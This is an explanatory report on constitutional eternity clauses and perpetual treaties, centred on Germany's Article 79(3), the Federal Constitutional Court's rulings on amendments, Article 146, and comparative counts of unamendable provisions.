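# Constitutional eternity clauses and the record of supposedly permanent political commitments

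## What makes a constitution or treaty permanent, and what counts as a way out?

An eternity clause, also called an unamendable clause, is a constitutional provision that forbids any amendment of a named rule or principle. The French constitution has one that protects the republic. The best-known example, Article 79(3) of Germany's Basic Law, protects principles including human dignity and democracy. Governments have also made treaties with one another that they declared perpetual. Attempts to make laws permanent go back at least to the Greek city-states, some of which threatened people who overturned certain laws with outlawry or the loss of their property. In 1665 Frederick III, king of Denmark and Norway, declared the law that founded his absolute rule valid for all time.

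### Who may change a constitution

A written constitution sets up the main institutions of a state, usually grants people rights against that state, and outranks every other law. Changing it therefore requires a power separate from ordinary lawmaking. The American colonies that became states in and after 1776 assigned this power in two ways. Pennsylvania and Massachusetts left changes to a new convention called for the purpose, while Delaware and Maryland let the sitting legislature make them under stricter rules than for a statute. Delaware and Maryland thus set up an amending power, which is a power created by a constitution to change that constitution's text. A convention like Pennsylvania's exercises constituent power, which is the power to make a new constitution. Constituent power is usually attributed to the people, and the old constitution does not bind it. The French politician Emmanuel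 Joseph Sieyès gave the distinction its classic names, *pouvoir constituant* and *pouvoir constitué*, during the French Revolution.

In 1758 the Swiss jurist Emer de Vattel argued that legislators who change the constitution destroy the basis of their own authority, because that authority comes from the constitution. An eternity clause is one response to this problem. It removes certain subjects from the amending power but leaves the people's constituent power intact, so on the usual theory they may still discard the whole constitution, including the eternity clause. Georgia's constitution of 1777 went further. It made it an "unalterable rule" that the assembly should expire every year, and since only a convention could alter the constitution, the rule must have been meant to bind the people's own convention.

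### The ladder of entrenchment

Entrenchment is any device that makes a rule harder to change than ordinary law. It comes in degrees.

The weakest protection against amendment is requiring a larger majority. Under Article V of the United States Constitution, an amendment normally needs two-thirds of each house of Congress and then three-quarters of the states. A temporary ban is stronger. Article 110 of the 1975 Greek constitution bars any amendment until five years after the last revision. Luxembourg once had a ban that depended on circumstances, protecting the Grand Duke's prerogatives from change during a regency.

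Some constitutions set an even higher bar for changing selected parts. Maryland's constitution of 1776 let two successive assemblies, with an election between them, change most of the text, but any change to the provisions about the state's Eastern Shore needed the votes of two-thirds of all members of each chamber. A delegate from the Eastern Shore proposed the rule, which gave his region a veto.

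The strongest form of permanence is an outright ban on amendment. In 1884 French republicans, who wanted to prevent a third restoration of the monarchy, added a sentence to the constitutional laws that barred any revision of the republican form of government. Bans differ in precision. ConstitutionNet's *Limitations to constitutional amendments*, a short guide for constitution drafters, contrasts clauses that protect something specific, such as the president's term in Honduras or Niger, with clauses that protect only the constitution's "spirit". According to the guide, vague clauses may cause more uncertainty than stability, because nobody can tell in advance which amendments they exclude.

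Some limits on amendment are unwritten. India's constitution has no eternity clause, and in 1951 its Supreme Court treated the amending power as unlimited. In 1973, with reasoning that resembles Vattel's, the same court held that Parliament could not use that power to alter the constitution's basic structure. The judges decide which features belong to that structure, and they include secularism and the separation of powers.

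In the chapter "Omnipotence and Immutability" of *The Paradox of Self-Amendment* (1990), the American philosopher Peter Suber distinguishes limits that protect a provision from limits on the amending body's competence. An amendment that contradicts a protected provision may still survive, since courts sometimes defer to the people's most recent decision. An amendment beyond the amending body's competence is void from the start. Judges who infer a limit from the nature of the amending power are generally making a claim about competence. Suber cautions that an implied limit, however good the moral or logical case for it, does not exist in law until courts heed it. By that standard, the basic structure doctrine is law in India, but similar theories are not law in the United States, where no court has ever struck down a federal amendment.

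### When a treaty is perpetual

The states that made a treaty jointly hold the power to change it, and no constitution above the treaty assigns that power. A treaty can be perpetual because the parties wrote that it should last forever, or because they set no end date and gave no party a right to leave.

Lawyers have long been uneasy with the idea of a perpetual treaty. In May 1963 the International Law Commission, the United Nations body of jurists that prepared the modern rules on treaties, debated a draft article on the subject. The *Summary record of the 689th meeting* (1963) records Herbert Briggs calling perpetuity "offensive to the legal mind" and another member calling it "a pious hope, not a historical reality". Briggs granted that a treaty could last a very long time. Britain had invoked a fourteenth-century treaty with Portugal during the Second World War to obtain bases on Portuguese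 islands. Sir Humphrey Waldock, who had drafted the article, replied that he had only meant treaties of indefinite duration.

The harder dispute was about treaties with no provision for ending them. The traditional answer was the Declaration of London of 1871, in which the European powers agreed that no state could release itself from a treaty without the consent of the others. In his report to the Commission, printed in the United Nations' *Law of Treaties*, Waldock doubted that this was still the general rule. Because so many modern treaties on trade and technical matters contained exit clauses, he thought the parties to such treaties should be presumed to have wanted a way out even when the text gave none. Several colleagues drew the opposite inference, that because states routinely write exit clauses, leaving one out is deliberate. Radhabinod Pal, the Indian member, sided with Waldock.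 He argued that states will disregard a duty they find impossible to reconcile with their interests anyway, so a small lawful exit was better than a secret one.

The outcome was the United Nations' *Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties* (1969), which entered into force on 27 January 1980 and has 118 parties. Waldock's critics largely won on exit clauses. Under Article 56, a state may not leave a treaty that has no provision on termination or withdrawal, unless the parties intended to allow it or the nature of the treaty implies a right to leave. Even then, the state must give twelve months' notice.

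Under the general rule in Article 54, a treaty can end as its own provisions allow or "at any time by consent of all the parties". The article makes no exception for treaties that their makers called perpetual. Waldock had already written in his report that even a so-called permanent treaty ends if the parties later agree that it should.

Article 62 deals with a fundamental change of circumstances, the old doctrine that lawyers know as *rebus sic stantibus*. A state may invoke such a change only if all of the following hold:

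- the parties did not foresee the change;
- the circumstances that changed were an essential basis of the parties' consent;
- the change radically transforms the obligations that remain to be performed.

A state also cannot use this argument against a treaty that establishes a boundary, or if it caused the change by breaching an international obligation to another party.

Under other articles of the Convention, the parties can end a treaty by all concluding a later one on the same subject (Article 59). A material breach by one side of a two-party treaty lets the other terminate it (Article 60). A treaty also ends if it conflicts with a new peremptory norm, a rule from which the international community permits no exception (Article 64). Peremptory norms can themselves change, but only through later norms of the same rank. *Terminating Treaties* (Helfer, 2012) counts thirteen articles of the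 Convention that provide exit rules for states that wrote none of their own.

The *Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties* does not apply directly to most of the famous perpetual treaties, because Article 4 limits it to treaties that states conclude after it has entered into force for them. Older treaties fall under customary law, the unwritten rules that states follow as binding. The difference may be small for the rule on changed circumstances. The Energy Charter's *Sunset Clause (Article 47 of the ECT) in relation to Article 62*, a legal note on a clause that prolongs an energy treaty's protections, describes that rule as well-established custom that a state can invoke only in exceptional cases.

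In law, a perpetual treaty is one that no party may leave without the others' consent. It is weaker than an eternity clause because the parties can always agree to cancel it.

### Can an amending rule change itself?

An eternity clause purports to withhold that freedom from the amending power. Whether it can depends on a puzzle about amending rules in general, which the Danish jurist Alf Ross set out in 1969. Suber reconstructs the puzzle as an inference in the chapter *Self-Application*. Suppose a constitution's amending clause makes an amendment valid if and only if it meets condition K1, say ratification by three-quarters of the states. Someone then uses that clause to replace K1 with another condition, K2.

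1. An amendment is valid if and only if it meets K1.
2. The proposal to replace K1 with K2 has met K1.
3. Therefore the proposal is valid law, and an amendment is valid if and only if it meets K2.

Step 3 contradicts step 1. An inference is invalid if its premises are consistent and its conclusion contradicts one of them, so if legal change works by inference, no amending clause can change its own substance. On this argument, it doesn't matter that the two conditions were never in force at the same time, because the new clause gets its authority from the old one through this inference.

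To explain how an amending clause can change, Ross posited an unwritten and unchangeable rule above the constitution: obey the authority that the clause sets up until that authority names a successor, then obey the successor, and so on. Suber, in *The Inference and Acceptance Models of Legal Change*, calls this "comical and unscientific" because the only reason to believe in such a rule is that it resolves the logical problem. He prefers the view of the Oxford legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart that law ultimately rests on acceptance by the people it governs and on the practice of officials. By the same reasoning, the parties to a contract can strike out its no-revocation clause, because the clause had force only through their agreement. American practice supports this view, since forty-seven states had changed their own amending clauses when Suber wrote, and no court had struck down any of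 those changes. He still regards the logical paradox as real, but thinks law can function despite it.

Hart also distinguished two kinds of unlimited lawmaking power. A *continuing* power can do anything except limit itself, as in the English doctrine that no parliament can bind its successors. A *self-embracing* power can limit even itself, permanently. An eternity clause that legislators add by amendment, as the French did in 1884, cannot be final if the amending power is continuing, but it may be if the power is self-embracing. For Suber, which kind of power a country has depends on what its courts and officials accept, and he found no American ruling that settled the question for constitutional amendments.

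A more practical gap is that a clause may protect something else but not itself. The last words of Article V provide that no American state shall lose its equal vote in the Senate without its consent. Nothing protects those words, so it is unclear whether Congress and three-quarters of the states could repeal them by the normal procedure and then take away a state's vote by a further amendment. Suber sees good policy grounds for either answer, and for his own analysis assumes that a clause which does not entrench itself can be repealed in the ordinary way. Drafters can close the gap by having the clause cover itself, as in Bosnia and Herzegovina, where one paragraph forbids any reduction of constitutional rights and any alteration of that same paragraph. ConstitutionNet reports that drafters do this only occasionally. An eternity clause without that protection is permanent only if judges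 read the protection into it or if no ordinary amending majority wants to repeal it.

### Text, interpreter, enforcer

Even a clause that protects itself from amendment has no effect by itself. A lasting commitment needs a text that sets out what was promised, someone to interpret it in doubtful cases, and someone able to enforce it.

A new interpretation can make a constitution easier to amend without changing its text. Benjamin Hoadly, an English bishop, told the king in a sermon of 1717 that whoever has absolute authority to interpret a law is "truly the Law Giver to all intents and purposes". Suber's *Amendment by Interpretation* describes a case in Indiana, where the constitution required a "majority of the electors" to approve an amendment. For 83 years courts took this to mean a majority of everyone entitled to vote. In 1935 a court took it to mean a majority of those who voted on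 the amendment, which was a lower threshold.

Treaties are weakest on enforcement. A state that wants to invoke changed circumstances must notify the other parties and, except in urgent cases, wait at least three months for objections. If the dispute is still unresolved after a year, the Vienna Convention provides for conciliation. It makes recourse to the International Court of Justice compulsory only for disputes about peremptory norms.

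Each of the six ways out works on one or more of these supports.

- *Two-step amendment*: legislators first amend or delete the clause that forbids a change, then make the change.
- *Replacement*: a country adopts a new constitution, and the old one's prohibitions lapse with it.
- *Reinterpretation*: a court or official reads a rule so that it no longer forbids what its authors wrote it to forbid.
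- *Hollowing out*: the text stays in force while practice stops following it.
- *Release by consent*: all the parties to a commitment agree to end or alter it.
- *Overthrow or breach*: someone ends the commitment by coup, revolution, conquest or open violation.

Invoking changed circumstances can fall under either of the last two. If the other parties accept the claim, the treaty ends by consent. If they reject it and the state leaves anyway, the exit is classed here as breach, whatever a court may later decide.

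This report classifies the outcome of a commitment separately from the route out of it. A commitment counts as revised if the people or states with power over it changed its terms by a recognised procedure and some promise on the same subject still binds them. It counts as evaded if the words stand but reinterpretation or hollowing out has deprived them of effect, and as abandoned if it has ceased to bind, lawfully or otherwise, and nothing equivalent replaced it. It counts as kept if the text, or a successor that repeats the promise, remains in force and those in power follow it. One commitment can pass through several of these states, and many are evaded for years before they are abolished. Kept commitments also differ in how much they show about whether such promises constrain anyone. A ban on restoring the monarchy is weak evidence of constraint in a country where nobody wants a king,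 and much stronger evidence where a majority wanted one and gave way.

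## How does Germany's eternity clause work, and has it ever blocked an amendment?

Article 79 of Germany's constitution, the Basic Law of 1949, creates the power to amend it and limits that power. Every amending law must change the text expressly. It also needs two-thirds of the members of the Bundestag, the elected chamber, and two-thirds of the votes in the Bundesrat, where the governments of the sixteen Länder (the federal states) sit. The third paragraph, the eternity clause, bars any amendment that touches the division of the Federation into Länder, their participation in principle in lawmaking, or the principles in Articles 1 and 20. *Ewigkeitsklausel* (2023), a dictionary entry by the Bundeszentrale für politische Bildung, the federal agency for civic education, quotes the clause in full. The Federal Constitutional Court in Karlsruhe has reviewed amendments against the clause since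 the start of the 1970s and has never annulled one.

### What the clause covers

The list is short, and everything on it is a principle, so the surrounding wording and institutions can change.

- Germany must remain a federation of Länder. No particular Land is safe, and in 1952 three south-western Länder merged into Baden-Württemberg.
- The Länder must keep a share in federal legislation. The words "in principle" leave open how large a share, and which laws need the Bundesrat's consent.
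- Article 1 declares human dignity inviolable, acknowledges human rights and binds all three branches of the state to the basic rights.
- Article 20 makes Germany a democratic and social federal state. All state authority comes from the people, who exercise it through elections and through separate legislative, executive and judicial bodies. The constitution binds the legislature, and law and justice bind the other two branches.

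The eternity clause names Articles 1 and 20, not Articles 1 to 20 as many people read it, so it does not make every basic right permanent. The Bundestag's *Basic Law for the Federal Republic of Germany* (2012), an official translation, lists the freedoms of faith, expression, assembly and association, among others, between those two articles, and the clause names none of them. The Bundestag's *60 Jahre Grundgesetz*, a statistical survey for the sixtieth anniversary in 2009, counted 54 amending laws, seven of which altered the basic rights. The 54 laws made 199 individual changes, 16 of them to basic rights. The changes to basic rights include the 1968 provisions on secret surveillance and the 1993 restriction of asylum, both of which reached the Court.

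The other basic rights have some indirect protection. If part of a right gives effect to human dignity, an amendment removing that part also affects Article 1. The main question in the German case law is how much of each right is protected this way.

Parliament has even amended the two protected articles. In 1956, when West Germany was rearming, it replaced a word in Article 1 to make clear that the basic rights bind the armed forces. In 1968 it added to Article 20 a right to resist anyone who tries to abolish the constitutional order. Most commentators think the eternity clause does not protect this right, because a parliament with limited powers cannot add to the list of things its successors may not do.

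Article 79(3) does not list itself among the provisions it protects. Read literally, it would therefore allow parliament to repeal the clause first and then amend the principles it protects. German lawyers mostly reject this reading because, they argue, the amending power cannot remove its own limits. No German parliament has tried it, so the Court has never had to decide the question in a case.

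### The Enabling Act and the mask of legality

The prevailing view among Weimar lawyers was that a two-thirds vote could change anything in the 1919 constitution, though a minority, including Carl Schmitt, argued that its basic decisions could not be amended. On 23 March 1933 the Reichstag, the Weimar parliament, used this procedure to pass the Enabling Act by 444 votes to 94. The Act let Hitler's cabinet make laws without parliament, including laws that departed from the constitution. The vote only appeared to meet the formal requirements, because the government had arrested the Communist deputies or driven them into hiding, and Nazi paramilitaries stood in the hall.

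The Enabling Act itself barred the cabinet's laws from affecting the existence of the Reichstag or of the Reichsrat, the chamber of the Länder, and required that the president's powers remain intact. Less than eleven months later the government abolished the Reichsrat, and in August 1934 Hitler took over the presidency, with no independent body to enforce either limit.

The drafters of the Basic Law had lived through this history. Ten German Länder, three of them in the Soviet zone, had already banned certain amendments in their constitutions of 1946 and 1947. In August 1948, a committee of experts meeting on the Bavarian island of Herrenchiemsee proposed barring any amendment that would abolish the free and democratic order. The Parliamentary Council, whose delegates from the western Länder began drafting the Basic Law in Bonn that September, replaced this general wording with the specific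 list in Article 79(3).

Thomas Dehler, a liberal delegate to the Council who later became the first federal minister of justice, argued that the clause should deny a dictatorship the "mask of legality", so that no revolutionary could claim to have set the constitution aside by lawful means. The Council did not expect the list to stop a dictator, but denying him that claim would make it harder for officials, judges and soldiers to justify going along with a coup by saying they were only obeying the law.

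The Basic Law backs the eternity clause with a stronger court than Weimar had. In its chronology, *Milestones in the history of the Federal Constitutional Court*, the Federal Constitutional Court notes that, unlike the Weimar Staatsgerichtshof, it can enforce fundamental rights and declare statutes void. Amendments can come before the court because they take the form of statutes. Under Article 94, as published by Bavaria's agency for civic education, the Bayerische Landeszentrale für politische Bildungsarbeit, the federal government, a Land government or a quarter of the Bundestag's members can ask for review. Individuals can file a constitutional complaint if a measure affects their basic rights.

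### The amendments that reached the Court

The table covers the six best-known judgments in which someone argued that an amendment, or a treaty with amendments attached, violated Article 79(3).

| Judgment | What the amendment did | Result for the amendment | Dissent on its validity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Klass, 1970 | allowed secret surveillance without recourse to the courts | upheld | three judges |
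| Land reform, 1991 | made expropriations of 1945–49 in the Soviet zone irreversible | upheld | none |
| Asylum, 1996 | denied asylum to people arriving through safe countries | upheld | none |
| Acoustic surveillance, 2004 | allowed the police to bug homes | upheld | two judges |
| Lisbon, 2009 | adapted the Basic Law to a new European Union treaty | upheld | none |
| Party funding, 2024 | allowed the exclusion of anti-constitutional parties from state money | upheld | none |

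The *Klass* case set the test. In 1968 Parliament amended Article 10, which protects the privacy of letters and telephone calls. The new sentence allowed a statute to keep surveillance permanently secret from its targets, and to replace court review with review by a body appointed by Parliament, if the surveillance served to protect the state or the democratic order. The Land of Hesse and several lawyers, including the public prosecutor Gerhard Klass, objected that this turned citizens into mere objects of the state and removed the judicial protection that belongs to the rule of law.

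Five of the eight judges upheld the amendment, using Dehler's argument about the mask as a reason to read Article 79(3) narrowly. They called it an exceptional rule, meant to prevent anyone from using an amending law to abolish the substance of the constitutional order and give a totalitarian regime legal cover afterwards. In their view, Parliament could modify even elementary principles in ways that fitted the system, and only an amendment that abandoned a principle altogether would fail. They held that the surveillance did not violate dignity because it did not express contempt for the value of the person.

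Judges Gregor Geller, Fabian von Schlabrendorff and Hans Rupp dissented. They had a strong textual argument, since the clause forbids amendments that *touch* the principles, and an amendment can touch a principle without abolishing it. They read the clause as protection against gradual decay as well as sudden overthrow. Schlabrendorff had taken part in a plot to kill Hitler in 1943, so he had experience of dictatorship to draw on. The majority feared that if every effect on a principle counted, the Court could veto a large part of ordinary constitutional reform, and Parliament would have no way to correct it.

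Later judgments kept the core of this test but changed its scope. In the land reform case, former owners and their heirs challenged a new Article 143, which Parliament had passed as part of the Unification Treaty Act, the thirty-sixth amending law in the Bundestag's official list, *Grundgesetz-Änderungsgesetze* (2023). The amendment ruled out the return of landed estates that the Soviet occupation authorities and their German helpers had seized without compensation between 1945 and 1949. The Court extended what the clause protects, holding that even the amending legislature must respect elementary demands of justice, including the ban on arbitrary treatment. It nevertheless upheld the amendment, because the Federal Republic was not responsible for acts of an occupying power before the Basic Law existed, and because the government could reasonably have believed that the Soviet Union would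 not agree to reunification without this concession. The Court did find that the principle of equality obliged Parliament to provide some compensation, which Parliament did by statute in 1994.

The Court marked the limits of the eternity clause most clearly in its asylum judgment. Nearly 440,000 people applied for asylum in Germany in 1992. The following year Parliament replaced the unconditional right of asylum for politically persecuted people with a long Article 16a, which withheld the right from anyone who entered from a European Community member state or another safe country. All of Germany's neighbours fell into those groups, so nobody who arrived by land could rely on the right any longer. The Court ruled that the right to asylum was not part of the protected core and that Parliament could have abolished it entirely. Judges Jutta Limbach, Ernst-Wolfgang Böckenförde and Bertold Sommer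 wrote separate opinions in companion cases, in which they criticised how the new rules on safe countries of origin and airport procedures worked but did not dispute the amendment's validity.

### Upholding an amendment by shrinking it

The Court has upheld six amendments, but it altered some of them substantially. In *Klass* the majority read conditions into the new Article 10 that its text did not contain. The authorities needed concrete grounds for suspicion, the reviewing body had to be independent, and targets had a right to be told once secrecy no longer served its purpose. The Court declared the surveillance statute void where it excluded such notice. In 1978 the European Court of Human Rights found no violation in the resulting system.

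The Court went much further in the acoustic surveillance case. Parliament had amended Article 13 in 1998 so that investigators of serious crimes could plant microphones in homes. The complainants included three liberal politicians: the former ministers Gerhart Baum and Sabine Leutheusser-Schnarrenberger and the former Bundestag vice-president Burkhard Hirsch. In its judgment of 3 March 2004, the Court held that human dignity is inviolable and so cannot be weighed against the needs of law enforcement. Dignity includes a core area of private life, in which people can express feelings and thoughts to those closest to them without fear that the state is listening. The state therefore may not listen there, however serious the crime. If such a conversation starts during a recording, officers must stop, destroy the recording and make no use of it.

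None of this was in the new Article 13. Six judges held that it did not have to be, because Article 13 had to be read together with Article 1. On that reading, the court upheld the amendment, but it found most of the rules implementing it in the code of criminal procedure unconstitutional, and Parliament had to replace them by 30 June 2005. The police could still bug homes, but under conditions that Parliament had not chosen.

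Renate Jaeger and Christine Hohmann-Dennhardt would have annulled the amendment itself. They argued that judges may interpret statutes in the light of the constitution, but that doing the same with an amendment rescues a text that Article 79(3) forbids. Even if judges supply the missing limits, the constitution's wording still appears to give the police more power than they may have. Jaeger and Hohmann-Dennhardt wanted a strict and unyielding reading of the clause, and thought it was too late to resist the beginnings and that the task was now to resist "a bitter end".

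The dispute affects what counts as a way out of the eternity clause. According to the dissenters, the majorities in 1970 and 2004 reinterpreted the clause, loosening an absolute rule by reading "touch" as "abandon". In the majority's view, the clause worked in 2004 because Parliament did not get all of the power it wanted. Both descriptions fit the 2004 judgment. The dissenters have the better case on *Klass*, the 1970 judgment, since the safeguards that the majority read into the text were modest and people lost access to the courts.

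In the most recent of the six cases, the Court did not have to save the amendment in this way. In January 2017 it had refused to ban the neo-Nazi National Democratic Party (NPD), because the party pursued unconstitutional aims but had no prospect of achieving them. Six months later Parliament amended Article 21 to let the Court strip such parties of public funding without banning them. The party, by now called Die Heimat ("The Homeland"), argued that the amendment was void because equal opportunity among parties belongs to the democratic principle in Article 20. On 23 January 2024 the Court rejected this argument and excluded Die Heimat from funding for six years. It accepted that party competition is essential to democracy, but found no breach because the rule applies only to parties that aim to destroy the protected core.

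The protection of the Länder has produced less litigation. A 1971 amendment gave the Federation power over the pay of Land civil servants. The Court upheld it in 1972, but remarked that the Länder are states only if they keep a core of their own tasks that nobody can take from them. A 2009 amendment prohibited the Länder from running structural deficits. Schleswig-Holstein's parliament challenged it as a violation of the Länder's statehood, but the Court dismissed the case in 2011 because only a Land's government may bring such a dispute.

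No amendment to the Basic Law has ever been annulled under Article 79(3). Christian Pestalozza, a constitutional lawyer at the Free University of Berlin, keeps a running table of changes to the Basic Law and the sixteen Land constitutions. His entries for the Basic Law since 2014 contain no annulment, and the earlier challenges all ended as described here. The table, *Deutsche Verfassungen* (Pestalozza, 2026), does record an annulment, but of a sentence in Bremen's constitution, which the Federal Constitutional Court struck down in 2015 because it conflicted with the Basic Law. An essay in APuZ (2019), the journal of the federal agency for civic education, groups the eternity clause with party bans and the forfeiture of basic rights as instruments that are used rarely or never.

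That record is weak evidence about how strong the clause is. Two-thirds majorities in Germany have so far required the agreement of parties that support the constitution, and none of them has wanted to abolish democracy or the Länder. Ministry lawyers may also have dropped ideas that the clause would have ruled out, and those would not appear in the case law. Judges also have a reason for restraint, because only a new constitution could overrule a judgment under Article 79(3). When the Court strikes down a statute, by contrast, a two-thirds majority can respond by amending the Basic Law.

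### Sixty-nine amendments, and protection for the Court

The Basic Law has been amended often despite the clause. By Pestalozza's count of 12 January 2026, Parliament had passed 69 amending laws. The Landtag von Sachsen-Anhalt's *Grundgesetz für die Bundesrepublik Deutschland* (2026), an edition dated 10 March, still lists the law of 22 March 2025 as the latest. The survey for the sixtieth anniversary estimated that the text had grown from about 11,000 words to more than 20,000 by 2009.

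The sixty-ninth amendment relaxed the limit on government borrowing, mainly for defence, and created a special fund for infrastructure. The outgoing Bundestag passed it after the election of February 2025 but before the new members took their seats, because the far-right AfD and Die Linke (the Left party) would together hold more than a third of the votes in the new chamber. Members who opposed this complained to the Federal Constitutional Court (Bundesverfassungsgericht) that the haste infringed their right to deliberate under Article 38. In an order of 20 March 2025, the Court noted that it had left open whether the procedure infringed their rights and had reserved the question for the main proceedings (Bundesverfassungsgericht, 2025). The governing parties were worried about the two-thirds requirement, an ordinary form of entrenchment, and the eternity clause played no part.

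The sixty-eighth amendment, of 20 December 2024, was meant to protect the Federal Constitutional Court, which enforces the clause. The Court had opened in 1951 under an ordinary statute that set out its powers, membership and procedure in detail. The Bundestag's *1. Februar 1951* (1951), an account of that law's passage, quotes the committee chairman Wilhelm Laforet, who thought the law cut so deep into constitutional life that almost the whole house ought to support it. Only the Communists voted against it. Despite this broad support, a later simple majority could have rewritten the law. Governments in Poland and Hungary had brought constitutional courts under their influence by changing the rules on judges and procedure, and German parties wanted to prevent this from happening in Germany.

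The amendment moved the core of these rules into Article 93: two chambers with eight judges each, a single twelve-year term, a retirement age and the Court's independence from the other organs of state. As Pestalozza notes, it also lets the legislature authorize the Bundestag or the Bundesrat to elect a judge when the other fails to do so. Parliament left one important rule, the two-thirds majority required to elect a judge, in the statute, so a simple majority can still abolish it.

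A two-thirds majority in both chambers added these rules and can remove them, but no majority can lawfully amend away the principles in Article 20. Whether the eternity clause would stop Parliament from abolishing the Court is unsettled. Article 20 binds the legislature to the constitution and requires courts of some kind, but it does not name a constitutional court, and the majority in *Klass* had accepted a substitute for judicial review in one field. The two-thirds requirement is therefore the only clear protection for the Court that interprets the eternity clause.

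More changes are under discussion. *Does Germany's Basic Law need an update?* (2026), a government-backed overview published in May, mentions children's rights, climate neutrality by 2045 and even stronger protection for the Court. In September 2026 the Greens put forward a motion to add climate adaptation and nature conservation to the Basic Law, according to *Grüne* (2026), a Bundestag news item. None of these proposals concerns the subjects that Article 79(3) protects from amendment.

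### How the clause came to limit European integration

The Parliamentary Council wrote Article 79(3) to guard against domestic enemies, but since the 1990s the clause has had its greatest practical effect on treaties among friendly states.

Article 24 of the Basic Law always allowed the Federation to transfer sovereign powers to international bodies. In 1974, in its first *Solange* ("as long as") decision, the Court inferred that this permission did not extend to changing the constitution's identity. The decision hardly mentioned the eternity clause, and its wording suggested that the legislature could change that identity by amendment. When Germany prepared to join the European Union in 1992, Parliament wrote a new Article 23. *German Constitutional Foundations of and Limitations to EU Integration* describes how that article codified the earlier limits and added others by referring to Article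 79. A transfer that changes the content of the Basic Law needs the usual two-thirds majorities and may not touch the protected principles.

Treaties do not usually injure an individual's basic rights, so the Court still needed a way for people to bring such questions before it. It found one in Article 38, the right to vote. If a treaty gives away so much power that the Bundestag has little left to decide, a citizen's vote loses its meaning. The right to an effective vote is part of the democratic principle, which belongs to the protected core, so any voter may ask the Court whether a treaty goes too far. In 1993 the Court accepted complaints on this ground against the Maastricht Treaty, which created the European Union, but it let Germany ratify.

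In the Lisbon judgment of 30 June 2009, the Federal Constitutional Court (2009) equated the principles in Article 79(3) with the identity of the constitution, and wrote that the clause takes that identity "even out of the hands of the constitution-amending legislature". It also held that nobody may balance the principle of democracy against other legal interests. The judges listed areas in which the Bundestag must keep room to decide, including criminal law, the use of force, taxes and spending, social policy, family law and education. The Court claimed the power to review European measures against this constitutional identity.

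The Court again gave conditional approval. It found no decisive objection to the Lisbon Treaty or the accompanying amendments, but it rejected a statute that gave the Bundestag and Bundesrat too weak a role when European institutions extended their own powers, and it held up ratification until Parliament had passed a better one. In 2012, during the euro crisis, it likewise allowed Germany to join the eurozone's permanent rescue fund on the condition that Germany's liability could not rise above about 190 billion euros without the consent of the country's representative.

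The clause has come closest to blocking something outright in a December 2015 case, which concerned an extradition rather than an amendment. Italy sought an American whom a court in Florence had convicted in his absence and sentenced to thirty years. The Constitutional Court invoked constitutional identity and overturned the German decision to surrender him, because punishment without a proper finding of guilt violates human dignity. It added that European law, properly understood, required the same result, which avoided an open conflict. In May 2020 the Court did declare European action unlawful, in a case about the European Central Bank's bond purchases, because the Bank had not shown that it had stayed within its powers. The Court found no violation of the protected core.

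In its Lisbon judgment, the Court held that Germany could not become a member state of a European federation by amending the Basic Law, however large the majority. Only the German people could take that step, by adopting a new constitution.

### Article 146 and the lawful exit

The Basic Law has provided for its own end since 1949. Donald Kommers, an American scholar of German constitutional law, explains in *The Basic Law*, a fifty-year assessment, that its drafters avoided the word "constitution" to mark the document as provisional, reserving that more dignified term until all of Germany could decide. Under Article 146, the Basic Law would lapse on the day a constitution adopted by the free decision of the German people came into force. "This Basic Law was never created for eternity, and yet it has endured," President Frank-Walter Steinmeier has said.

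When East Germany's government collapsed, Germany could reunify in two ways. Under Article 146 of the Basic Law, Germans could have written a new constitution together. A working group of the Round Table, the forum in which the East German opposition negotiated with the old regime, drafted one and wanted a popular vote on it. Under the old Article 23, territories could join the Federal Republic. The governments chose accession, which was faster and legally safer, and the Basic Law took effect in the east on 3 October 1990.

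Article 146 could have lapsed once Germany had unified, but parliament kept it and added a clause stating that the Basic Law applies to the whole German people now that unity and freedom have been achieved. According to an article in APuZ (1991), the change fulfilled a duty under the Two Plus Four Treaty, in which the two German states and the four wartime Allies had settled the terms of unification. The treaty required Germany to remove anything in its constitution that might imply further territorial claims. A joint commission of the Bundestag and Bundesrat then considered constitutional reform until 1993 but did not propose replacing the Basic Law or holding a referendum.

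German lawyers have disagreed about the reworded Article 146 ever since. Some think it no longer has any effect, because the one event it was written for has happened. Others think it remains in force but gives no more freedom than Article 79, so a new constitution would need two-thirds majorities and have to respect the eternal principles. A third group reads the text literally and holds that Article 79(3) limits only the amending power, while the constituent power of the people can adopt any constitution it wants, which Article 146 confirms is lawful.

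If the third camp is right, the nickname "eternity clause" has always been slightly wrong. On this view, Article 79(3) originally banned certain amendments only until reunification, which would bring a new constitution. Since 1990, Germans have been free to use Article 146 whenever they choose. Strictly classified, the clause is therefore no longer an absolute prohibition but a constraint, a rule that makes certain changes much harder by requiring a new constitution. The reply is that hardly any eternity clause binds the constituent power, and that the Basic Law merely puts this in writing. The difference matters mainly to officials. Under most constitutions they would have to choose between the old order and the new, but in Germany they could claim that the old constitution allowed the move to the new one.

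In its Lisbon judgment, the Federal Constitutional Court treated Article 146 as still operative and as the only way for Germany to join a European federal state. It left open whether the universal character of human dignity, freedom and equality would bind even the people when they make a new constitution in legal continuity with the old, and it has not given a final answer.

Article 146 also does not specify who may call a vote, how many people must take part or whether a bare majority is enough. It requires only that the people decide freely. Scholars who want Article 79(3) to apply here too see a danger in this, because a movement that won a referendum on an authoritarian constitution could cite Article 146 and wear the mask of legality that Dehler wanted to take away. Lawyers who defend the exit answer that a vote under intimidation, like the Reichstag's in March 1933, would not be a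 free decision, but a court would again have to be willing to make that argument.

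## How common are unamendable clauses, and how long do they last?

More than half of the constitutions adopted between 1989 and 2013 contain an unamendable clause. Few of these clauses are old, and the early ones mostly ended when their constitutions were replaced. Germany's eternity clause has lasted 77 years, while half of all national constitutions are gone within about 19.

### Why the counts differ

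In *Unconstitutional Constitutional Amendments*, the legal scholar Yaniv Roznai examined 742 national constitutions from 1789 to 2015 and found unamendable provisions in 212 of them (29 percent). In two earlier counts, he found such provisions in 172 of 537 constitutions (32 percent) and 82 of 192 (43 percent).

The likely reason is the age of the constitutions in each set. Fewer than 200 national constitutions are in force at any one time, so the set of 192 probably contains those in force, whereas the set of 537 must include hundreds that have lapsed. Old constitutions seldom had eternity clauses. Roznai (2017) reports in *Towards A Theory of Constitutional Unamendability* that 17 percent of constitutions from 1789 to 1944 had them, compared with 27 percent of those from 1945 to 1988 and 53 percent of those from 1989 to 2013. Most of the older constitutions have lapsed, so including lapsed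 constitutions tends to lower the average.

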